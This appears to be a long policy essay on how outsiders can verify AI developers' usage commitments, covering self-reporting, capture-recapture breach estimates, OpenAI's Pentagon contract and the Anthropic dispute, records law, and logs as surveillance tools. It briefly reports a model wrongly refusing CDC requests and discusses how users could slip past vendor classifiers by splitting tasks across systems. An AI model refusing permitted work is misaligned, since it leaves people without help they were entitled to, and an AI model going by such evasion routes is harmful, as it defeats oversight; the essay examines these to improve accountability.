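American prosecutors may be more lenient with companies that report their own misconduct. The U.S. Department of Justice declined to prosecute Balt, a medical device company, over bribes that two people had allegedly conspired to pay to a French physician. One reason was that Balt had disclosed the misconduct promptly and voluntarily, while its internal investigation was still under way. The two people were still indicted. Cruise, by contrast, offered to cooperate only after learning that the government was investigating. It received some credit for cooperating but still had to pay a criminal fine.

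For AI developers, the discount on the fine may be too small to matter. If a report would cost the invented developer a $5 million contract, reducing a $1 million fine won't persuade it to report. A regulator could reduce the other costs by keeping the report confidential, but then the public couldn't use it to judge whether the developer kept its promise. Delaying publication for a few months might be a reasonable compromise, since the developer could fix the fault and warn the people affected before the bad press.

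The discount for self-reporting should also expire quickly. A company that can claim it at any time has an incentive to wait and see whether anyone notices. The company should lose the discount once a victim, journalist or employee has reported the event, and it should have to preserve its logs from the day of discovery.

### A second observer

It is much harder for a developer to leave something out when another organization has its own record of the event. For example, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic each published an account of the institute's July 2026 hacking test of Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had trained the model and the institute had designed the test, so each had a reason to emphasize the other's part in what went wrong. This makes the facts on which they agree more credible than they would be in either account alone. Comparing the accounts doesn't help with events that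 only one organization could see.

A second, independent record of how customers use a model is seldom as easy to find, but some outsiders may have one. A cloud company that resells the model may run its own classifiers. A charity that helps victims of stalking may keep notes on cases where the stalker used a chatbot. These outsiders will find only some of the breaches, but the overlap between their list and the developer's can be used to estimate how many breaches both have missed.

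Biologists use this method, capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back, and see what share of a second catch carries a mark. Suppose the invented developer finds 90 breaches in a year and outsiders find 40, of which 36 are also on the developer's list. The developer has found 36 of the outsiders' 40, or 90 percent. If it found the same share of all breaches, the total is 90 ÷ 0.9, or 100. The general formula is

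*N* ≈ *a* × *b* / *m*

where *a* and *b* are the lengths of the two lists and *m* is the number of breaches on both. The lists contain 94 different breaches between them, so about six remain undiscovered. With numbers this small, chance alone produces a typical error of about four in the total.

The estimate depends on the two lists being independent, and it is too low if both sources find the easy cases. Suppose there are 200 breaches, 100 by people who openly ask where a former partner lives and 100 by people who disguise their purpose. The developer finds 90 of the 100 open breaches and the outsiders find 40 of the 100, but neither finds any of the disguised ones. The overlap is still about 36 and the estimate is still 100, half the true number. The estimate is therefore best read as a minimum when both sources depend on similar clues.

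The estimate will instead be too high if victims mostly report the disguised cases that the developer's classifier misses, because the two lists will hardly overlap. If the charity passes each case to the developer, which then adds it to its own list, the overlap will be artificial and the developer will appear to have found everything. Each list therefore has to record who found a breach first and when, and the checker needs enough detail to recognize the same breach on both.

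The list of breaches reported by outsiders must also be long enough to support a reliable estimate. In the invented developer's one-page report, outsiders complained about two breaches, and the search later found both independently. The formula would therefore estimate 51 breaches in total, the same number the developer had confirmed. But the planted test sessions suggested that the search caught about 73 percent of breaches. At that rate, it had about a 53 percent chance of catching both, so finding them is almost no evidence that the developer had found every breach.

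## When the customer is a government

A charity that helps stalking victims can supply a second list of breaches, but it won't see what a military does with AI on a classified network. People under military surveillance seldom know it, and the officials who do know can't discuss it in public. In 2026 the Pentagon signed agreements to run several companies' models on its classified networks. One of those companies, OpenAI, says it can check for itself whether the military keeps to the agreed limits.

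### The dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and Anthropic had granted some of them exceptions to its usage policy before the Pentagon told it in late 2025 to remove its remaining restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them, but refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

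Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February 2026 to change its mind. It didn't, and that day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label meant to keep saboteurs out of sensitive systems.

The Pentagon applied the label under two laws, and Anthropic challenged it in two courts, with opposite results. On 27 August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticizing it. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the label under the other law by two votes to one. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC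 v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take it.

Meanwhile, the Pentagon has signed agreements for its classified networks with seven other companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, DW reported. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) cites a Pentagon official as saying that about 90 percent of the department's classified work had moved off Anthropic's models by September.

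### OpenAI's three red lines

OpenAI reached its agreement on the day of Anthropic's deadline and published parts of it the next day. The company named three red lines, uses it says it won't allow. The table compares them with the published contract wording.

| Red line | Published contract wording | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| No mass domestic surveillance | No "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information; no intentional domestic surveillance of Americans | What counts as surveillance, and as intentional |
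| No directing of autonomous weapons | The system won't "independently direct" them where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control | Which cases require human control |
| No high-stakes automated decisions | No high-stakes decisions that need a person's approval under the same rules | Decisions for which no rule requires a person |

The contract prohibits less than OpenAI's public red lines. If no rule required human control of a particular weapon, the military could let the model direct it without breaching the quoted clause, although this would cross OpenAI's red line. Anyone checking compliance therefore has to specify whether they are testing the contract or the red lines. The contract also allows "all lawful purposes", almost the same phrase that Anthropic had refused.

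OpenAI added the ban on intentional surveillance on 2 March, after public criticism. The new wording also covers tracking Americans with personal data bought from companies. OpenAI says the Pentagon affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service without a new agreement. Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, told The Intercept (2026) that he didn't believe this provision was in the contract. Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds. Outsiders can't check whether he is right without the contract's full text.

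*Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) argues that the contract wording lets the Pentagon decide what the limits mean, because it defines them by reference to laws and policies that the government interprets. The word "intentionally" is a particular problem. Suppose an analyst asks the model to map a foreign spy's contacts, and it produces profiles of forty Americans. The Pentagon could call the profiles incidental, and the log entry would look the same whether they were intended or not.

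OpenAI says the contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules as they stood when it was signed, so the Pentagon can't loosen the limits by rewriting its policies. Tillipman replies that nobody can assess how this works without seeing the whole agreement.

### What OpenAI can see

The military reaches OpenAI's model only through the cloud, and OpenAI runs the safeguards, including classifiers that it can update. OpenAI says this arrangement will let it "independently verify that these red lines are not crossed".

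Anthropic had much less information. The California court found that the version of Claude for national security customers had a monitor that scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic couldn't see the scores or the prompts. The monitor also couldn't block anything. The court called the usage limits "purely contractual". Anthropic's chief executive told a reporter he didn't know whether the military had used the company's tools in an airstrike that killed Iranian schoolchildren, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026).

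If OpenAI's arrangement works as described, its classifiers can examine every prompt and answer that passes through its service, but not what the military does with the answers. For example, an analyst could ask the model for a program that matches phone locations to names, which would look like an ordinary coding request. The analyst could then run the program on another system against data about Americans.

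The limit on autonomous weapons is easier to check in one respect, because an inspector could confirm where the models are installed without reading any prompts. OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon itself, which the agreement doesn't allow. But the military could use a cloud model to choose targets for a drone that runs other software, and an inspector couldn't tell from the model's location whether it had directed the attack.

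A classifier's flags are useful only if somebody can read the text behind them. OpenAI says that security-cleared engineers will help the government and that cleared safety researchers will be "in the loop". The published wording doesn't specify whether they can read flagged sessions, how long those sessions stay on file or whether the Pentagon can refuse access. The answers may be in a contract amendment of 27 February that The Intercept obtained, but the government blacked out its entire "System Oversight" section. The same amendment lets OpenAI's engineers work alongside military commands to help them use the system, so the people closest to a possible breach may also be responsible for making the deployment succeed.

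The contract requires intelligence work that handles private information to have a "defined foreign intelligence purpose", but a reviewer often could not tell the purpose from reading a flagged session. A search for an American's movements might be part of an authorized investigation into a foreign spy, or an officer might be tracking a former wife. The authorization would be in a government file, not in the prompt. FBI auditors who reviewed surveillance searches could read the reasons for them, and OpenAI's reviewers would need the same access.

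### What happens after OpenAI finds a breach

Staff with security clearances can discuss secret work only with people who are cleared for it and need to know. An OpenAI engineer who discovered a breach might not be able to tell the company's board, and couldn't publish the transcript. She could report the breach to the Pentagon's inspector general. *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, from Forethought, a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI, calls for better protection for national security whistleblowers, especially those who want to talk to Congress.

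This makes OpenAI's public statements hard to interpret. If the company announced that it had found no breaches, outsiders couldn't tell whether its reviewers had seen every session or none. It could help by publishing the share of sessions its classifiers covered, the number of flags its staff were allowed to read and the number of times the Pentagon refused a request. These figures wouldn't have to reveal any operation, though the Pentagon might object to publishing even the volume of use.

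OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the government broke the terms. Tillipman explains that this is a weak remedy because the breach would already have happened. Under an ordinary federal contract, a company also usually has to keep working during a dispute and seek money afterwards. The agreement may instead be an "other transaction", a type of deal outside the usual contracting rules, in which case OpenAI has only the remedies it negotiated.

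The government might not let a company stop supplying it. Before excluding Anthropic, Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct industry in the national interest, to make the company supply Claude without its restrictions. Tillipman also cites a *Washington Post* report that the administration would use government powers to keep Claude until it had a replacement.

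The Pentagon now has several suppliers, so it depends less on any one of them. It is therefore less likely to force a company into a deal, but a company also has less leverage when it threatens to leave. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that he expected at least one competitor to offer the military whatever it wanted. A company that reports a breach may therefore lose the contract to a competitor that doesn't check for them.

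### The case for "all lawful uses"

The Pentagon's best argument is about democratic authority. Voters choose the president, Congress writes the laws that limit the military, and courts interpret them. If an AI company's executives, whom nobody elected, can forbid a lawful operation, they have taken a decision that belongs to people whom voters can remove. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the military.

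People who like Anthropic's two limits might object to what another company demands. Its owners could oppose defending a particular ally, or define surveillance so broadly that the military couldn't track a foreign agent in Chicago. With seven suppliers, soldiers could face seven sets of rules, and each company could revise its own.

Vendor limits also make a system less dependable in an emergency. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had expected the military to call them in real time to request an exception. A commander under missile attack can't wait for a company to answer. Automatic safeguards can fail too. In 2025, a standard commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the government to fix this, but a similar delay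 in combat could get people killed.

Even an accurate classifier would cause many wrongful refusals at military scale. The invented developer's first-stage classifier flags 0.1 percent of innocent sessions. If it blocked every session it flagged, a military with a million lawful sessions a day would face about a thousand wrongful refusals daily.

Monitoring by a vendor also creates a security risk. A file of flagged military prompts could reveal planned operations, secret sources and gaps in what the military knows. Foreign spies would want it, and every additional reader could leak it. The vendor's reviewers may also misjudge what they read because they don't know the intelligence behind an order.

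The appeals court accepted that the risk was for the Pentagon to judge. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority found that the Pentagon "had ample support" for treating continued use of Claude as a national security risk. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) criticizes the California decision for giving too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses.

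The California court found little evidence that Anthropic had such control in practice. Once the military had installed Claude, the company couldn't change it or shut it down. The court also found no evidence that Anthropic had sought a role in operational decisions beyond its usage limits. The fear that a developer could interrupt an operation applies more to OpenAI, which runs its own safeguards and could block a request partway through one. This arrangement gives OpenAI better evidence, but also more power over its customer.

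A monitor that records without blocking would avoid most of that problem. The Pentagon has strong arguments against letting a company stop lawful operations or read secret prompts, but they don't apply to letting a government inspector read the same logs. "All lawful uses" is itself a limit, and someone outside the chain of command has to be able to check that it is being followed.

There is a separate dispute over whether requiring use to be lawful is enough. The Federation of American Scientists' *What exactly does "all lawful use" of AI mean?* (2026) warns that AI could combine legally obtained datasets into much more powerful surveillance than any of them would allow alone. Anthropic made a similar argument in its negotiations. If they are right, Congress could change the law for every supplier. That would protect people more broadly than a contract, which protects them only from the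 customer that signed it, and it would answer the Pentagon's objection that a company was making the rules.

The appeals court's ruling may also discourage companies from asking for checks. CCIA, a technology trade body that supported Anthropic in court, argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what can count as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain. A smaller company that depends on military sales might decide not to propose an audit clause.

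### The contract that may have been a draft

Checking whether the military kept a promise requires knowing what it promised. The Intercept sued under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to request federal records, and obtained more than 400 pages about the Pentagon's AI contracts. The records covered deals, and later amendments to them, that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI signed in July 2025. Each deal was worth up to $200 million.

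One OpenAI document, labelled "P00003", contained a request for a model with "minimal refusal rates". This would matter to a checker because a model's refusals are one of the safeguards that OpenAI says protect its red lines. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, describes what happened when The Intercept tried to establish whether OpenAI and the Pentagon had signed that version:

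- The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft.
- A separate document, which OpenAI and the government signed on 6 February, indicated that they had agreed to a version of P00003.
- A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that the document with the clause was the signed contract.
- Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation.
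- OpenAI said the document was an earlier draft, that it had rejected the clause and that the Pentagon had agreed to remove it.

The Pentagon also denied that the phrase was in any active contract. The government's lawyer later said the released document was not the final version and promised the correct one, but gave no date. OpenAI's explanation is plausible, since negotiators often reuse a version number while they edit. But if the government's own lawyer could mistake a draft for the contract, an outside checker could easily test the military's conduct against the wrong text.

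The papers are also a poor basis for comparing companies. Those on Google and xAI contained no oversight section like OpenAI's, but the government hadn't yet released those two companies' agreements for classified networks, where such a section would be most likely to appear.

The Merkle trees that protect logs could help here too. When both sides sign a contract, they could hash each clause, combine the hashes into a root, sign the root and give copies of it to outside witnesses. If the government later released one clause and kept the rest secret, anyone with the root could verify that the clause came from the signed version. Each clause would need a long random number added before hashing, since a hash alone doesn't hide predictable wording. This would settle which words the parties signed, but they could still disagree about what a word like "intentionally" means.

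### Records that exposed government use

Microsoft has shown that a company can investigate a government customer without reading the customer's files. In August 2025, the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call jointly reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft forbids customers from using its services for mass surveillance of civilians. Its president, Brad Smith, said the company would search its own business records, such as financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, to respect customers' privacy.

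In September, Smith announced that these records supported parts of the reporting. They included evidence that the Israeli defence ministry had used Microsoft's AI services and its cloud storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft then disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions. The business records could confirm what the ministry had bought and where it stored data, but not what the recordings contained. The journalists had learned about the contents from their sources.

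The journalists' report also gave Microsoft something specific to look for. In May, before the report came out, Microsoft had announced that an earlier review had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. Searching for one unit's storage in one country is much easier than searching for any misuse. OpenAI's billing records could support a similar check if someone came forward with a specific allegation, though an American company might find it harder to cut off its own government than a foreign one.

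Police search logs in the United States have exposed misuse more directly because they record the purpose of each search. Flock Safety sells cameras that read licence plates, and many police departments let others search their cameras. Officers must enter a reason each time. Some departments released their logs under public-records laws, and in 2025 the news site 404 Media used such data to show that local police were running searches for federal immigration agents, who had no contract with Flock. Some states, including Illinois, restrict the use of their plate data for immigration enforcement.

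404 Media also found that a Texas officer had searched more than 83,000 cameras across the country for a woman who, according to the reason entered in the log, had had an abortion. The sheriff said her family was worried about her safety. That explanation could be checked against police records that EFF later obtained, which showed that deputies had opened a "death investigation" into the abortion.

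The log's reason field is useful only if officers fill it in candidly. An officer who expects outsiders to read the log can type "investigation" and reveal nothing. A better system would require a case number, which an auditor could check against the case file. The Pentagon could require the same for any AI session that involves information about an American.

Full transcripts can help test whether a person reviewed an AI's work, which billing data and search reasons could not. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, studied 1,974 ChatGPT sessions from Kingsland, Georgia, to test the city manager's assurances that this review took place. A reader can compare what the model wrote in such sessions with what the city then issued. Changes to the text are good evidence that somebody reviewed it. Identical text is weaker evidence that nobody did, because an official may read a good draft and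 approve it unchanged. If the city published a fact that the model had invented, that would be much stronger evidence of a poor review.

### Officials' prompts as public records

Outsiders can run checks like these only if the government keeps the records and has to release them. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* explains when federal agencies have to keep AI records. GovExec's *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records* (2026) dates the guidance to 21 August.

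Under the guidance, a prompt is likely to be a federal record if an agency saves it in its own system and staff circulate it or use it for official purposes. Text that stays only on an outside platform such as ChatGPT or Claude isn't necessarily a record, and neither is preliminary research that an official never uses or shares.

The rule for audit trails is the most troubling for a checker because it lets an agency lawfully delete evidence of a breach before anyone has a reason to investigate. An agency may log everything its employees do with AI, but keeping the log doesn't make it a federal record. It becomes one if, for example, the agency captures it and uses it to investigate an employee. Until then, the agency can delete it without an approved schedule.

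Even prompts that count as records may soon be destroyed. If an agency needs a record for less than 180 days, it can destroy the record as soon as it has no further use for it, unless it has financial or legal reasons to keep it. It can also destroy a record used to create another record once the new one exists. An agency might therefore destroy a prompt that produced a surveillance report as soon as the report was finished.

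The National Archives has reasons not to treat every AI prompt as a record. Federal employees may soon produce millions of prompts a day, many no more important than notes on scrap paper, and preserving them all would cost money and create privacy risks. But each agency decides for itself which of its AI materials are records. In *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances*, Ramzanali and Mullins (2026) argue that agencies effectively shield their decisions from oversight when they fail to create records of their AI use.

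Some local governments have a broader rule. Guidance from King County, in Washington State, treats both prompts and outputs as public records if they concern county business, and how long the county keeps them depends on what they contain. A North Carolina appeals court has also rejected a narrow reading of "public record". A city had argued that a survey on a contractor's website wasn't its document because officials had only linked to it. UNC School of Government's *The Intersection of Artificial Intelligence and the Public Records Act* applies the case to AI. By the court's reasoning, a chat stored on an AI company's servers might count as a public record.

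People with a right to the records may still be unable to find them. JD Supra's *Navigating the Digital Tide*, written for public ports in Washington State, warns that a records officer may miss chats that employees keep in separate accounts on outside platforms. A city that gave its staff a single official account could search their chats much more easily.

For classified work, public-records law can do little more than preserve the evidence. The Freedom of Information Act exempts properly classified material, so a journalist who requested prompts from a military network would probably be refused. But a court or congressional committee might later be able to read the prompts if nobody had deleted them.

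### Logs that legislatures and courts could read

Forethought proposes a law that would require agencies to log all their AI use and treat the logs as federal records. This would reverse the National Archives' approach to audit trails. Software would flag suspicious AI behaviour to an outside body, such as a congressional committee or a court like the one that supervises foreign-intelligence surveillance. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates spending and programs for Congress, would get more capacity to audit AI in national security.

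The proposal answers the Pentagon's objection to vendors policing the military, since elected legislators and judges would do the checking. It also suits the problem better than an AI company's private promise, because a law would apply whichever company supplied the model and because, as Forethought points out, government contracts often require zero data retention.

Forethought acknowledges that some of its rules could slow the government's adoption of AI, and prefers safeguards that don't greatly reduce what the systems can do. Logging fits that preference better than blocking because it doesn't interrupt an operation, and the prototypes described earlier could record an event in a fraction of a second. Passing a law is harder, but Congress must pass defence and intelligence bills every year, and Forethought suggests adding provisions to those.

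The outside body would need enough staff to review what it received. Suppose the military runs 10 million sessions a quarter, of which 10 are breaches, and uses the invented developer's first-stage classifier. The classifier would flag about 10,000 sessions, only nine of them correctly. Reading the flagged sessions at ten minutes each would take about 1,670 hours, which is full-time work for four people with security clearances. Their salaries would be affordable, but the reviewers would also need the files that explain why each official made the request.

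Access to records doesn't ensure honesty, either. The surveillance court found more than once that the government had misdescribed its programs, even though the court could demand explanations. An agency could move an embarrassing project to an unlogged system, or log a false purpose for it.

Congress could have the agency send a committee the latest root of its log each day. This would expose later changes to the log without revealing prompts or other secrets. The committee would still need a way to detect sessions that never entered the log. A company that runs its model in the cloud, as OpenAI does, could supply a count of the sessions it served, and cleared auditors could compare that count with the number in the agency's log. The company wouldn't have to read prompts or judge military decisions.

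## How records become tools of surveillance and control

An auditor can count sessions without reading prompts, but a count can't prove a breach. To prove that a customer used a model to track a former partner, the auditor needs the account, times, prompts and answers. A log with those fields also exposes everyone else who used the model. The hypothetical developer's log would hold about a million innocent conversations for each one that broke the rule. The conversations that broke it contain the address and routine of the person tracked, and a leak would put her in danger again.

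### The order to keep deleted chats

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for copying its articles, and other publishers brought similar cases. They wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduced their work, and the evidence was in its answers to users. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all the output logs that it would otherwise delete. OpenAI normally erases a chat within 30 days of the user deleting it, but under the order it had to keep deleted chats from people who had nothing to do with the lawsuit.

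The district judge, Sidney Stein, let the order stand. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he called it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they were infringing copyright. Someone checking a usage commitment could make the same argument, since a customer who had tracked a person would have good reason to delete the evidence.

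The order covered individual users, small teams and most API customers, according to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025). Large organizations on enterprise plans, universities and customers with zero data retention were exempt. From 26 September 2025, OpenAI no longer had to keep new chats. In October it was still holding some data from April to September. It said only a small, audited legal and security team could open this data.

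In January 2026, Stein also upheld an order for OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million conversations, as reported in ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. OpenAI had offered to search for conversations involving the publishers and produce only those. That would have exposed fewer users, but the publishers would have had to trust OpenAI's search. With a random sample, they could look for cases that the search missed, but more users lost privacy. Auditors also want to choose their own records so that they can look for missed cases.

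OpenAI says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* that it complied after masking personal details and restricting copying, and that the Times had first demanded 1.4 billion conversations. In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Even when names are masked, neighbours may still recognize a user who mentions a rare illness, a small town and a job at its only school.

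Other litigants will probably want users' chats too. In April 2026, OpenAI (2026) published instructions for lawyers seeking user data in civil cases. A divorce lawyer, for example, could find a spouse's conversations very useful.

### Warrants and government demands

In 2025, a unit of the US Department of Homeland Security that investigates child sex crimes sought a ChatGPT user's records. According to Gizmodo, Forbes described this as the first known federal search warrant asking OpenAI for user data. The suspected administrator of a child abuse website had talked with an undercover agent about using ChatGPT. The prompts appeared unrelated to the crimes, but investigators could use them to find the account.

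Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, calls this a reverse prompt warrant. Investigators use it to find out who wrote a known prompt, whereas they use an ordinary warrant to find out what a known person wrote. This warrant was for a single account. But if OpenAI can find one account from a prompt, it can probably list every account that sent the same prompt, and police could ask who had looked up the route of a protest. In an earlier post, Stanford CIS (2025), Stanford's internet and society centre, asked whether prosecutors would look for a friendly judge to approve a broader search.

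Police requests for stored records can grow quickly. Police used geofence warrants to ask Google which phones had been near a place at a certain time. Once Google started complying, Pfefferkorn writes, these warrants grew to more than a quarter of all those it received in the United States. Google eventually changed how it stored location data so that it could no longer answer them. EFF concludes that police and private litigants will eventually seek any large store of user data.

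American law is unsettled on what police need to obtain users' prompts. OpenAI's policy requires a warrant or its equivalent before the company discloses what a user wrote, while xAI's also mentions subpoenas and court orders. Pfefferkorn argues that the Stored Communications Act, which restricts when companies may disclose people's electronic communications, covers both prompts and answers. But on 3 December 2026, a federal judge in California found that OpenAI had failed to show that the Act applied to ChatGPT. The ruling concerned whether to seal court papers, so it doesn't decide what police need. The law firm Perkins Coie says it is also unresolved whether the Fourth Amendment, which protects against unreasonable searches, covers chats.

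AI agents give governments more personal data to request. *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence* (Abdalla, 2026) summarizes a discussion at the Global Network Initiative, a group of companies, academics and civil-society organizations that works on privacy and free expression. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, told participants that an agent connected to someone's email, workplace messages or browser may have access to private correspondence, browsing history, screenshots and login credentials. AI companies may also keep what their systems have inferred about a user.

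O'Shaughnessy sees retention and product design as important limits on government access, because a government can obtain only what the company has kept and can link to a person. Decisions about retention and design also determine what an auditor can check. Suppose a developer forbids political disinformation and keeps flagged conversations to prove that it enforces the rule. In a country where criticizing the president is a crime, police who obtained those conversations would have a list of suspects.

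So far the demands are few. Pfefferkorn calls the number OpenAI receives "shockingly minuscule" for a company with so many users. That number could grow, as it did for geofence warrants, which were also few at first.

### When the developer calls the police

A developer can also send records to the police without being asked. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account whose user had described scenarios involving gun violence. Staff reviewed the account and banned it, but did not tell the police. In a letter to a Canadian minister, OpenAI said it did not tell them because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning". The user opened another account after the ban. On 10 February 2026, the 18-year-old killed eight people, six of them children, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself.

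In this case the record, the search and the human review all worked, but the process failed at the last step, when OpenAI decided whom to tell. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized for not alerting the police, DW reported. By late February OpenAI had changed its rules and said that under the new ones it would have referred the case to the police, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter’s messages* (2026).

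Another case supports reporting. In March 2026, a man in Florida told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. He listed the places she often went and described waiting for her in a gym car park. OpenAI reviewed the conversation and told the FBI. He later pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation, according to the Korean news story *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026). His lawyer said he had never owned the guns he claimed to have bought, but a developer that had deleted the chats unread could not have warned anyone.

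The argument against reporting users to the police is that most people who write about violence aren't planning any. They may be writing a novel or describing a nightmare. According to SeekYourSounds, OpenAI has said it avoids excessive enforcement partly because a police visit can be distressing. Its reviewers may also be overstretched. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing messages, and a former member who felt she read people's diaries for a living.

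OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 but gave no baseline for comparison (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). The company plans to publish reports from early 2027. To judge the policy, a reader would need to know how many referrals led the police to a real threat, how many led them to visit an innocent person, and how many threats OpenAI reviewed but didn't refer.

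Canada's Bill C-34 would make chatbot companies set up crisis protocols for cases involving self-harm, suicide or violence, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026). If such protocols include reporting to the police, the log that shows whether a developer enforces its rules will also identify suspects for the state.

The Tumbler Ridge chats have since become evidence against OpenAI. Survivors, victims' families and the British Columbia government are suing the company, which tried to keep the chats sealed, citing Canadian privacy law among its reasons. The California judge ordered their release on 8 December, except for conversations about weapons and explosives, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). She noted that no person or body in the province had asserted a privacy interest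 and that the province opposed sealing. Even a developer that is sincerely concerned about its users' privacy can benefit from hiding what its model told them.

### Employers

An employer has a legitimate reason to keep its own log, because it may be the only one that can tell which of its staff broke a developer's rule. On ChatGPT's enterprise plan, the customer's administrators decide how long to keep conversations.

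Once the log exists, a manager can use it to judge staff. Even a record that shows only who has signed up for a tool, with no prompts, is enough to discipline someone. For example, in 2025 Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, said on a podcast that he had given engineers about a week to start using AI coding tools and then fired some who had no good reason for not doing so.

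An employer could learn much more from a log that includes prompts, such as who had asked about parental leave, a union or how to resign. An employer that wants to check whether staff followed one rule can limit the search to that rule. For example, a hospital could search prompts for patients' names and show managers only the matches. The remaining risk is that the hospital keeps the full log and later searches it for something else.

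### Whether people change what they write

The best-known evidence on how people react to being watched predates chatbots. In June 2013, newspapers revealed that the NSA was collecting internet data on a vast scale. Jonathon Penney, in *Chilling Effects* (2016), found that views of 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism fell by about 20 percent afterwards. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker, in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, found that Google searches fell for terms that people thought might get them into trouble with the US government.

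Neither study could randomly assign people to be watched, and interest in a topic can fade for reasons other than surveillance. Both also measured reading and searching, not conversation. The effect could be stronger for chatbot users, who may reveal more than someone typing a search term, or weaker if they forget about the log because the chatbot feels like a private conversation. More than a billion people a week use OpenAI's models, so the publicity about the preservation order didn't drive most users away.

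If people do write more carefully, the log becomes less useful for finding breaches. A woman who wants to leave a violent husband may decide not to ask for advice. The husband may disguise his questions about her phone, or ask an open-weight model on his own computer instead. The developer would then lose both an innocent user's trust and the evidence of a breach.

### What the holder of the log can do

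The organization that keeps the log decides what others learn from it. In a motion for sanctions in the copyright case, the News Plaintiffs (2026), who include The New York Times, accuse OpenAI of misleading them and the court for two years. OpenAI had said it couldn't readily search its output logs for their articles, but the publishers say an OpenAI witness later revealed that the company already had tools to do so, along with 78 million conversations with identifying details removed. They also allege that OpenAI kept deleting logs despite the preservation order, and so lost or replaced more than a million of the 20 million conversations they were due to receive.

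OpenAI used an AI tool to make 19 billion redactions in the first version of the sample, or nearly a thousand per conversation. The publishers quote Wang as calling the result "unusable", and OpenAI delivered a less redacted version about five weeks later. OpenAI accuses the publishers of trying to "rewrite history" and avoid proving their case, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). Whoever is right, the publishers needed many motions and a second, court-ordered interview of the witness to test what OpenAI had told them about its own records, and an auditor without a court's backing would have had to take the company's word.

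A company can also use its logs to protect itself. Anthropic filed at least nine police reports in 2026 about threats against its staff and offices, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026). Five were about threats made in conversations with Claude, and Anthropic gave the police information that identified the users, even when its own security staff doubted that the threats were credible. Anthropic was the possible victim, the only witness and the judge of how serious the threat was, though a company does have to be able to report a death threat. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, found no published threshold for such reports.

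User data can help a company hunt for whistleblowers. In December 2022, ByteDance, which then owned TikTok worldwide, admitted that employees had looked up journalists' TikTok data to find out whether they had been near ByteDance staff suspected of leaking. An AI developer would have more revealing data, because a worried employee might ask the company's own chatbot what the law allows her to disclose. Anthropic plans to have AI search its internal records for worrying behaviour by insiders. This could catch someone stealing a model, but a badly designed search could also flag an engineer collecting evidence for a regulator.

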